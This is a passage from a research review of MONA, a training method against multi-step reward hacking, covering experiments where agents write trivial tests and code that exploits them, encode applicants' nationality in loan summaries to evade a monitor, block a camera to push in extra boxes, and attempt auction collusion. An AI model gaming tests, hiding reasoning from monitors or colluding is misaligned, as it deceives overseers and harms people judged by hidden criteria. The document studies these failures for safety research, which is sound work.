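Something similar could happen in the coding task. The penalty for long code in step 2 rewards the model for writing as little as possible. If this became a general habit, the model might also write simpler tests in step 1. A model that could only be equally brief in both steps would write trivial tests whenever brevity gained it more in step 2 than the 0.1 it would lose in step 1. Training would give the tests no credit for making the code easier to write, but the model would still write trivial tests and code that exploits them.

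A large language model has many parameters and receives different prompts for writing tests and writing code, so it can learn different habits for each. Interference seems more likely in long tasks whose steps look alike, such as fifty similar commands in a terminal. Nota and Thomas point out that policies reliably share behaviour between states when an agent can't observe everything or chooses its actions with a function such as a neural network.

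### An outer loop can restore the incentive

Even if every update is perfectly myopic, the same strategies still earn the highest total reward, and any other part of the development process that responds to total reward can select for them. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) calls an incentive "hidden" if the reward is available but the learner wouldn't learn to pursue it. The paper shows that changing the training method can reveal such an incentive without any change to the reward.

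Their test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own past self.

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always raises the current reward by 0.5 and lowers the next step's reward by 1. An agent that always defects averages −0.5 per step, and one that always cooperates averages 0. A myopic learner should defect, so in this test cooperation is the sign that a far-sighted incentive has influenced the learner.

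Agents trained with a simple policy gradient and $\gamma = 0$ almost always defected. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, a common way to tune settings such as the learning rate, with populations of 10, 100 and 1,000 agents. This method trains the agents in parallel and replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20% every $T$ steps. With large populations and small $T$, the agents often learned to cooperate, although each still trained only on its present reward.

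Selection over a longer period explains part of this. When Krueger and colleagues replaced the outer loop with a policy gradient on the total reward of the last $T$ steps, cooperation appeared only when $T$ was greater than 1. But population-based training produced cooperation even with $T = 1$, when the outer loop compares agents on a single reward. An agent that cooperates now probably cooperated in the previous step too, so it tends to earn 0, while a habitual defector earns −0.5. The present reward therefore reflects the agent's past behaviour, and selecting on it favours agents that usually cooperate.

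The same correlation can mislead a myopic learner without any outer loop. Krueger and colleagues tested Q-learning, which estimates the average reward of each action, with $\gamma = 0$ and a random action 10% of the time. The agent couldn't observe its previous action. In 10 of 30 runs it mostly cooperated, because it usually cooperated after cooperating and so underestimated the reward for defecting. These runs had an unfavourable start, which included one artificial memory of defecting for a reward of −0.5. Without a similar start, the agents always learned to defect. A MONA developer who estimates scores from averages should therefore give the estimator access to the relevant parts of the state.

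Krueger and colleagues also tried a remedy called context swapping, which moves the agents between copies of the environment so that each one inherits a situation that another agent created. An agent that cooperates therefore benefits a competitor. Context swapping reduced cooperation to nearly the level seen without selection, though cooperation still reached 20% in some runs with 10 agents and $T = 1$.

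Swapping didn't work in Krueger and colleagues' simulated recommender system, described earlier. Selection made the networks there accurate sooner, but it also made users' interests and the mix of users who stayed change faster. Among equally accurate networks, selection caused extra change only when accuracy was above about 60%, which suggests that only fairly capable networks could exploit the incentive. Swapping had no significant effect on these changes. Krueger and colleagues think it was unsuitable because the user populations drifted apart, so a good recommendation in one copy could be a bad one in another.

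### Choosing checkpoints and settings

A developer who trains several MONA models and releases the one with the highest measured return is running an outer loop by hand. Suppose each of 20 training runs has a 5% chance of producing a model that writes trivial tests by accident, and that such a model gets a return of 1.7 while the others get 1.55. The chance that at least one of the 20 models has the hack is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or about 64%, and the developer will pick such a model whenever one exists. Selection therefore raises the risk of releasing a model with the hack from 5% to about 64%, even though no update rewarded the hack.

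Choosing once among finished models is weaker than population-based training, because it can only select a hack that some model already has. Population-based training copies parameters many times during a run, so it can build up a strategy gradually. Repeatedly continuing training from the best checkpoint comes close to what Krueger and colleagues tested.

Developers might tune the horizon itself. In the coding example, lengthening it from one step to two raises the measured return from 1.55 to 1.7, so a developer who chose the horizon with the highest return would switch MONA off. The same problem arises if a developer tries several versions of the overseer's instructions and keeps the one whose agent earns the most. Farquhar and colleagues avoided most of this problem by choosing settings that worked for both methods, without tuning them to a particular quantity.

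Adding up the step scores doesn't help, because their sum is the measured return. It is safer to compare models from the same starting situations. In the coding task, the developer could score each model's tests, then score the code it writes for a fixed set of tests that someone else wrote. A model that writes easy tests for itself gains nothing from them in this comparison. This applies the idea behind context swapping to evaluation. Developers can also compare models on a trusted measure of quality, if they have one, but a hidden hack may raise that measure too.

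### Goals that the update doesn't reward

All of this concerns which behaviour training strengthens. Richard Ngo objected in 2020 that a network may learn goals of its own, which can extend further into the future than any reward it received. Suppose one model's only goal is to score well on each step, while another's goal is for the project to succeed. If an overseer approves of steps because they help the project, both models take the same actions and get the same scores, so the update doesn't favour the short-sighted one.

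Non-myopic approval may even make the far-sighted model more likely. Carlsmith argues in *Scheming AIs* (2023) that training a model to pursue long-term goals makes it more likely to acquire goals that extend beyond the training episode. He applies this both to long episodes and to short ones "aimed at inducing long-term optimization", which fairly describes MONA. A goal of achieving the result might be simpler for a network to learn than a separate rule for what the overseer likes in each situation. Purely greedy training would create less of this pressure but would also produce a less useful agent.

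Still, MONA discourages far-sighted behaviour whenever that behaviour lowers the reward for the current step. If the far-sighted model writes trivial tests and gets a reward of 0.7 when it could have got 0.8, the MONA update makes trivial tests less likely, whatever the model's reasons for writing them, whereas ordinary training would make them more likely.

Farquhar and colleagues tested whether MONA can remove such behaviour once an agent has it. In the gridworld, they started from a network that always blocked the camera and pushed in both boxes, then trained it with MONA, using approval derived from a policy that behaved as intended. The network unlearned the hack and learned to push in one box, in about as many steps as a network trained from scratch. Three trials gave similar results. This shows that MONA can remove a hack an agent has already found, as well as steer an agent away from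 discovering one.

The result is less informative about hidden goals. The small network performed the hack in every episode, so training always had something to correct. A more capable model might recognize when it is in training, choose the actions that the overseer prefers, and pursue its own goal after release. Neither the myopic update nor the ordinary one can penalize behaviour that never occurs in training.

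Farquhar and colleagues write that MONA "just removes the incentive from RL" for multi-step hacks. They add that if developers succeed in giving a model a character, it may pursue hacks that its reinforcement learning doesn't directly encourage. A model's goals could also come from the human writing it learned to imitate, or from other tasks on which developers trained the same network with ordinary reinforcement learning. If developers use MONA for only one kind of task, later rewards can still reinforce earlier actions in the others.

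Choosing among trained models by score makes this worse. If a few models in a batch have far-sighted goals that happen to raise the measured return, a developer who keeps the highest-scoring model will tend to keep one of those, even if the developer applied MONA correctly to all of them.

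## What have the experiments shown?

Theorem 3.1 is a deduction about two diagrams, so no experiment can confirm it. Experiments can show whether ordinary reinforcement learning learns the multi-step hacks that its diagram allows, and whether a neural network trained with MONA avoids them. Farquhar and colleagues built three small environments to test both, each with a multi-step hack they knew about in advance.

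In the experiments, both methods used the same rewards. The MONA agent had neither a better overseer nor extra information, so any difference in behaviour should come from how training assigned credit. The ordinary agent also received a separate score for each step, so its hacks are evidence that step-level scores alone aren't enough to prevent hacking.

### Tests and code

The coding example in earlier sections is a simplified version of the first environment, Test-driven Development. The environment represents work that nobody can check directly, so the developer has to rely on the agent to help define success. The agent reads a short Python problem and writes ten tests. It then sees the problem again with its tests and writes the code.

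Each problem also came with ten to twenty reliable tests, which the experimenters used only to measure how good the code really was, not to reward either agent. They started from a public collection, Mostly Basic Python Problems, and found many wrong tests and ambiguous descriptions in it. To remove ambiguous problems, they had a language model write 20 solutions to each problem and grouped the solutions by which tests they passed. They kept a problem only if the largest group led the second largest by at least half of all the solutions. They then had a language model write more problems and filtered them the same way. The final set had 1,149 problems, 649 for training and 500 for evaluation.

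The agent was Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google model from 2024. It had already been trained so much on similar problems that more training would hardly have improved it. Farquhar and colleagues therefore told it in the prompt that it was a "bad programmer" and should write an incorrect solution, so that reinforcement learning had something to improve. They believe this odd starting point affects exploration in subtle ways. They report that without the prompt, ordinary training still leads to the hack, while MONA still avoids it but teaches the model nothing new. In early versions of the task, however, the model tried to hack so rarely that both methods produced safe agents.

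The experiment compared ten agents trained with each method, using different random seeds. The ordinary agents earned more measured return, almost by definition, since only they were maximizing it. But the MONA agents' code did much better on the reliable tests.

The two kinds of agent behaved similarly at first, and after 300 to 400 training steps both made fewer obvious mistakes. By about step 500, the ordinary agent had found a way to avoid solving the problem. Asked to sort a list, it wrote ten copies of a test whose list was already in order, and then a function that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent called Python's built-in sorting function. This took eight more characters than returning the input, which reduced its reward by 0.016 under the length penalty, so even on this very easy problem the ordinary agent gained a little by not sorting. Later in training, the ordinary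 agent settled on repeating one test and returning a constant.

The hack was especially attractive because the score for the tests counted only a tenth as much as the score for the code. An ordinary agent that gave up the whole test-quality score would lose 0.1, and could earn that back by making its code 50 characters shorter. For a MONA agent, the low weight doesn't change which tests score best, because its reward for writing tests doesn't include the code score. It only makes the updates for that step smaller. The task therefore favours finding a difference between the methods, and a heavier weight on the tests might have made that difference smaller.

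This experiment tests the theorem's claim that the agent has no incentive, when it writes the tests, to control the later code or its reward. Farquhar and colleagues confirmed that both kinds of agent tried multi-step hacks during training. This check matters because an agent that never tried the hack would have avoided it under any objective. The result still depended on the grader, which probably favoured comprehensive tests. The experiment also supported the theorem's other claim about MONA, that incentives within the present step remain, since agents sometimes hard-coded the outputs.

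Some of the difference between the coding agents could come from how MONA shapes exploration rather than from the missing incentive. Lindner told Filan that an agent trained with MONA can quickly discover good first steps and then spends more of its training continuing from them.

### Loan decisions

The second environment, Loan Application, represents an agent that hides its reasoning from a monitor. The agent summarizes an application for a $5,000 loan, then accepts or rejects it after seeing only its own summary.

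The experimenters generated the applications by computer. They drew an income at random and set expenses to the same amount plus random variation with a standard deviation of 10% of income. They labelled an application "accept" if income exceeded expenses and "reject" otherwise, then flipped 30% of the labels at random. Finally, they made every applicant labelled "accept" Welsh and every applicant labelled "reject" English. Cash flow therefore agrees with the label 70% of the time, and nationality always does.

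A decision that matches the label earns 1 and any other decision earns −1. An agent that uses only cash flow can match the label at most 70% of the time, for an average of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, while one that knows the nationality can average 1. If an agent's average stays clearly above 0.4, information about nationality must be getting through the summary, even if nobody can find where.

A frozen copy of Gemini 1.5 Flash served as the monitor. It rated how much each summary mentioned or alluded to nationality on a scale from 0 to 10, and each point reduced the agent's reward by 0.1. The agent had no private space for reasoning, so the monitor received everything the agent wrote.

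Farquhar and colleagues ran five seeds for each method. The MONA agents reached about 0.4, and the ordinary agents went well above that. Both kinds almost entirely avoided the monitor's penalty, which averaged less than 0.002.

To confirm the cause, the experimenters changed the nationality in each application and left everything else unchanged, including the label. An agent that relied on nationality alone would get every decision wrong, and its reward would fall from 1 to −1. The ordinary agents' reward dropped sharply, while the MONA agents' reward hardly changed.

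The transcripts suggest how the ordinary agent did it. One applicant was a teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113. When she was Welsh, the summary praised her "very low debt-to-income ratio", which doesn't seem to fit the figures. When she was English, it warned that she had very little disposable income. At other times the agent made a summary more negative by pointing out that the application didn't include a credit history, although none of the applications did.

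As in the coding task, the result bears on the theorem's claim about later rewards.

### What the flipped sign reveals

In one run, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally rewarded the ordinary agent for mentioning nationality. The agent still hid it, even though mentioning it openly would have earned up to 1 extra point of reward in step 1 and made step 2 easy. This is evidence against the idea that the monitor taught the agent to hide nationality.

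The model's existing reluctance, perhaps a result of its safety training, therefore seems to be the main reason it encoded its reasoning. This makes the experiment a less convincing demonstration of an agent learning to evade a monitor. But it also means that a model can start to encode its reasoning when nobody penalizes it for reasoning openly, which is arguably more worrying.

The accident also affects the experiment's value as evidence about MONA. If the penalty was close to zero throughout, the reward in step 1 barely distinguished one summary from another. The MONA agent would then have been training on the greedy objective with almost no approval, and its usable summaries would have come from the model's default behavior. The loan task is therefore good evidence for the myopic half of the method but almost none for the approval half.

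### Does the loan hack need two steps?

Farquhar and colleagues measured coordination by comparing the agent's decisions with those that a frozen, untrained model made from the same summaries. They call the result the learned decision advantage,

$$\frac{R_{\text{agent}} - R_{\text{frozen}}}{R_{\text{agent}}},$$

where $R_{\text{agent}}$ is the average reward for the agent's own decisions and $R_{\text{frozen}}$ the average reward for the frozen model's decisions.

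With ordinary training, the advantage started low and gradually rose to about MONA's level of around 50%. The paper interprets this rise as a sign that the ordinary agent had developed its own code.

However, a high advantage doesn't prove that there is a code. If the MONA agent earns 0.4, an advantage of 50% means that the frozen model earns about 0.2 from the same summaries, so the agent matches the label 70% of the time and the frozen model 60%. The MONA agent does better without a code because it has learned to decide by cash flow, while the frozen model also weighs factors unrelated to the label, such as education and occupation. Some of the ordinary agent's rising advantage could come from the same kind of learning.

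The frozen model did worse on the ordinary agent's later summaries while the agent itself did better. This is better evidence that the late hack is multi-step, because learning to decide well wouldn't by itself make the summaries harder for another reader to use. The early hack tests delayed reward more than coordination.

### Blocking the camera

The third environment, Camera Dropbox, allows much longer sequences. It is a 4×4 grid containing an agent and two boxes, with a hole in the bottom left corner and a camera in the bottom right corner that watches the hole. The agent earns 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 for each step. The episode ends when the camera sees a box go in, or after 50 steps.

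The designers want one box in the hole. But an agent can first push a box into the camera's line of sight, then push in both boxes without ending the episode. If the honest solution takes ten steps and the hack takes twenty, the returns are 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 and 2 − 0.2 = 1.8. (The numbers of steps are invented.)

To calculate approval, Farquhar and colleagues first computed a policy that was optimal for the intended reward, which subtracts 1 for a second box. They then scored each action by the return that policy would go on to earn. Lindner explained to Filan that this return uses the flawed reward, but the policy never exploits the flaw. Blocking the camera earns no extra approval because the policy wouldn't go on to push in a second box. This is the same construction as in Theorem C.4, with an honest expert.

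The task was solved by value iteration, with optimization horizons from 1 to 50. With accurate approval and a horizon of one, the agent pushed in a single box. As the horizon grew, it began to block the camera, first from starting positions where the hack took few steps and then from nearly all of them. Lindner said the change comes when the horizon is long enough to connect blocking the camera with pushing in the second box.

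This experiment comes closest to the theorem's assumptions, because the agent is optimal for its objective. It tests the version with a horizon of $M$ steps. In this setup, the agent is almost mathematically certain not to hack at short horizons, so the experiment's contribution is to measure how wide a range of horizons a developer can choose from that are long enough for the agent to do the job but too short for it to cheat.

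### Unreliable and missing approval

How far ahead the agent must look to do the task well depends on the quality of the approval. When Farquhar and colleagues added random errors to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon. A move towards the goal and a move away from it typically differ by only about 0.02 in the expert's future return, because the detour takes two extra steps. In one setting the errors had a standard deviation of 0.9, so they could easily hide that difference. Looking further ahead lets the agent find the actual reward for a box.

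The errors don't change how many steps the hack takes, so the safe range shrinks only because its lower end rises. Lindner told Filan that the range was still fairly wide, with horizons of roughly five to 15, and that noise did far less damage than he had expected. But these agents were no longer using strict MONA, which has a horizon of one. The noisy runs are evidence that a compromise between MONA and ordinary reinforcement learning can work if the developer can find the safe range.

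With no approval, the agent again needed a longer horizon to solve the task, but it avoided the hack better than an agent with very noisy approval did. A random error of 0.9 is nearly as large as the reward for getting a box in the hole, so noisy approval can by chance reward a step towards blocking the camera.

In a variant with four partly transparent boxes, the agent needed one, two or three of them to block the camera. The more boxes it needed, the longer the horizon could be before it learned the hack. Larger boards lengthened both the hack and the honest solution, and the overall pattern stayed the same. A developer with a real task wouldn't know the length of the shortest hack, so they couldn't use results like these to determine the safe horizon. Farquhar and colleagues say the developer would have to make a conservative guess.

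### Starting from an agent that cheats

The same contrast appeared when a small neural network trained with PPO replaced the table of values. On average over ten runs of each method, MONA led to the intended behaviour and ordinary training led to the hack.

The coding task left open whether the method prevents hacking by changing the agent's incentive or only by steering its exploration away from the hack. In this experiment, a network that started out hacking in every episode unlearned the hack. Steering exploration can't help an agent that already hacks every time, so changing the incentive was enough by itself, at least in this experiment. Farquhar and colleagues plot only the best of their three runs.

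The result also goes slightly beyond the theorem, which guarantees only that the agent has no incentive to set up the hack. To unlearn the hack, the agent needs a reason to do something else. Here, the reason was that moves towards the honest solution received higher approval than the detour to the camera. Without that difference, a MONA agent could have kept blocking the camera indefinitely.

### The auction that nobody rigged

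Farquhar and colleagues also describe an environment that didn't work out. Two agents competed in a series of auctions. Each had a private limit, the most the item was worth to it, and when it won, it earned the difference between that limit and the price. In every episode, each agent had the higher limit in exactly half of the auctions.

Suppose the limits in one auction are 10 and 6. If both agents bid up to their limits, the first wins at about 6 and earns 4. If the second lets the first have the item for a penny, the first earns 9.99. The second earns nothing either way, so it has a reason to step aside only if the first does the same for it in a later auction. The experimenters expected agents to learn this arrangement under ordinary training but not under MONA, which trained them on one auction at a time.

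The MONA agents did bid up to their limits, but the ordinary agents eventually did too. Along the way, the ordinary agents tried several ways to collude, such as announcing their limits, opening at half or a quarter of the limit, or opening at 0.0001 with a high limit and at 0.01 with a low one. Their rewards jumped when collusion worked, but they never settled on it. Farquhar and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of training two agents at once over much longer episodes.

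No hack took hold in the auction, so it is not evidence that MONA prevents one. The agents had the incentive to control the future that the theorem attributes to ordinary agents, and they even found ways to act on it, but training didn't make the behaviour persist. Ordinary training did produce persistent multi-step hacks in the three main environments, but those were chosen for the purpose, so they don't show how often it would do so in other tasks.

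(An auction could take many turns, each with a response from the other agent. By the paper's own definition, the MONA agents were therefore optimizing over several steps.)

### Heath's extension

Nathan Heath, an independent researcher, ran new experiments in Camera Dropbox in 2026. His study appears to be the only published follow-up that tests MONA itself. The first two columns of figures below come from result files that the original team released, and the last column comes from his own runs.

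| Behaviour | Ordinary training | MONA, exact approval | MONA, best learned approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks the camera and hacks | 91.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Pushes in one box as intended | 7.7% | 99.9% | 11.9% |
| Fails at the task | 0.7% | 0.1% | 88.1% (the remainder) |

The difference between 91.5% and 0.0% is the clearest number available for MONA. Heath read it from the released data without repeating the long neural-network runs behind it, so his report of it isn't an independent replication. He did rerun the version that uses value iteration.

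His new experiment tested approval from a learned model instead of a perfect expert. He trained two simple classifiers on examples from recorded episodes. One estimated the probability that an action belonged to intended behaviour, the other the probability that it belonged to a hack, and the approval was the first probability minus the second. None of the agents trained this way returned to frequent hacking.

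Heath's agents had little chance to learn to hack. He trained them for between 768 and 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment. The best run had 1,536 steps, or about 31 full-length episodes if each step is one move on the board. The agent's average return under the intended reward was −0.363, not far above the −0.5 it would get by wandering around until time ran out. An agent that can barely push one box into a hole won't manage to block a camera and push in two. Heath makes this point himself, and asks whether the absence of hacking reflects MONA or just an approval signal too weak to train anything. An ordinary agent that learned to hack within the same 1,536 steps would help settle the question, but he mainly compares his agents with the long runs.

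The design has another limitation that longer training wouldn't remove. To train the second classifier, someone has to label which episodes contain the hack. MONA is supposed to work when the overseer can't detect the hack, so testing it with an overseer that has learned to recognize the hack is easier than the problem MONA is meant to solve. The labels also depend on how earlier episodes turned out, which makes the overseer's approval mildly outcome-dependent.

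Heath discloses that most settings had a single run and that language models helped write the code, run some of the experiments and edit the paper. His work is best taken as a working setup for testing learned approval, and the interesting experiments still need to be run.

### What small tasks leave out

A two-step task has room for only one preparatory action, so it can't show whether approval alone can guide an agent through a fifty-step project, or whether small errors in approval add up along the way. It also can't show much about an overseer whose judgement the agent gradually distorts. Camera Dropbox has longer sequences, but its approval came from a policy that had already solved the task. Lindner conceded to Filan that one could simply have copied that policy, which is why the team added noise.

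None of the experiments tested the case MONA is meant for, an agent more capable than its overseer. In the language tasks, the agent, the grader and the monitor all started out as the same model. The experimenters simulated a limited overseer by not having it check how much of the problem the tests covered. This is a reasonable stand-in for an overseer who overlooks something, but a weaker one for an overseer who couldn't understand the agent's plan after studying it.

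The experiments also can't measure how much performance is lost by using MONA. In all three environments, a higher measured return meant worse behaviour, so an agent that ignored later rewards was bound to score well on the true measure. Lindner acknowledged to Filan that the team had looked at situations where MONA helps performance. A fair test of the loss would need a task with an accurate reward and good strategies that the overseer doesn't foresee.

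Recent work on related problems suggests what larger tests might find. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) trained chatbots against a learned model of human preferences, in single replies and in whole conversations. In both cases, the preference score kept rising while performance on a separate benchmark, MindEval, first improved and then fell. The chatbots learned several of the same tricks in both settings, such as asking many questions at once. These tricks can raise the score within a single reply, so MONA would leave the incentive for them in place. Training over long conversations therefore doesn't necessarily teach an agent multi-step hacks.

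The same paper cites earlier findings that chatbots trained on rewards for the next turn improve that turn at the expense of the conversation as a whole. Myopic training has this effect when the approval takes too little account of later effects, and neither of MONA's two language tasks was long enough to show it.

Multi-step hacks in language models have had less attention. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) leaves training over several turns to future work, though it suggests hacking may become more pronounced when a model can exploit a reward through a series of actions. One reason may be the difficulty of rewarding individual steps accurately, which *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* notes takes expertise and careful annotation.

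Lindner told Filan that the team had wanted realistic demonstrations and had started with far more complex coding and multi-agent tasks. The models of the time didn't explore sensibly enough for reinforcement learning to improve them, with or without MONA. He expected this to be much easier by 2025. He would pick a task for which people want the best possible agent and work out how to apply MONA to it, rather than design another environment around a known hack.
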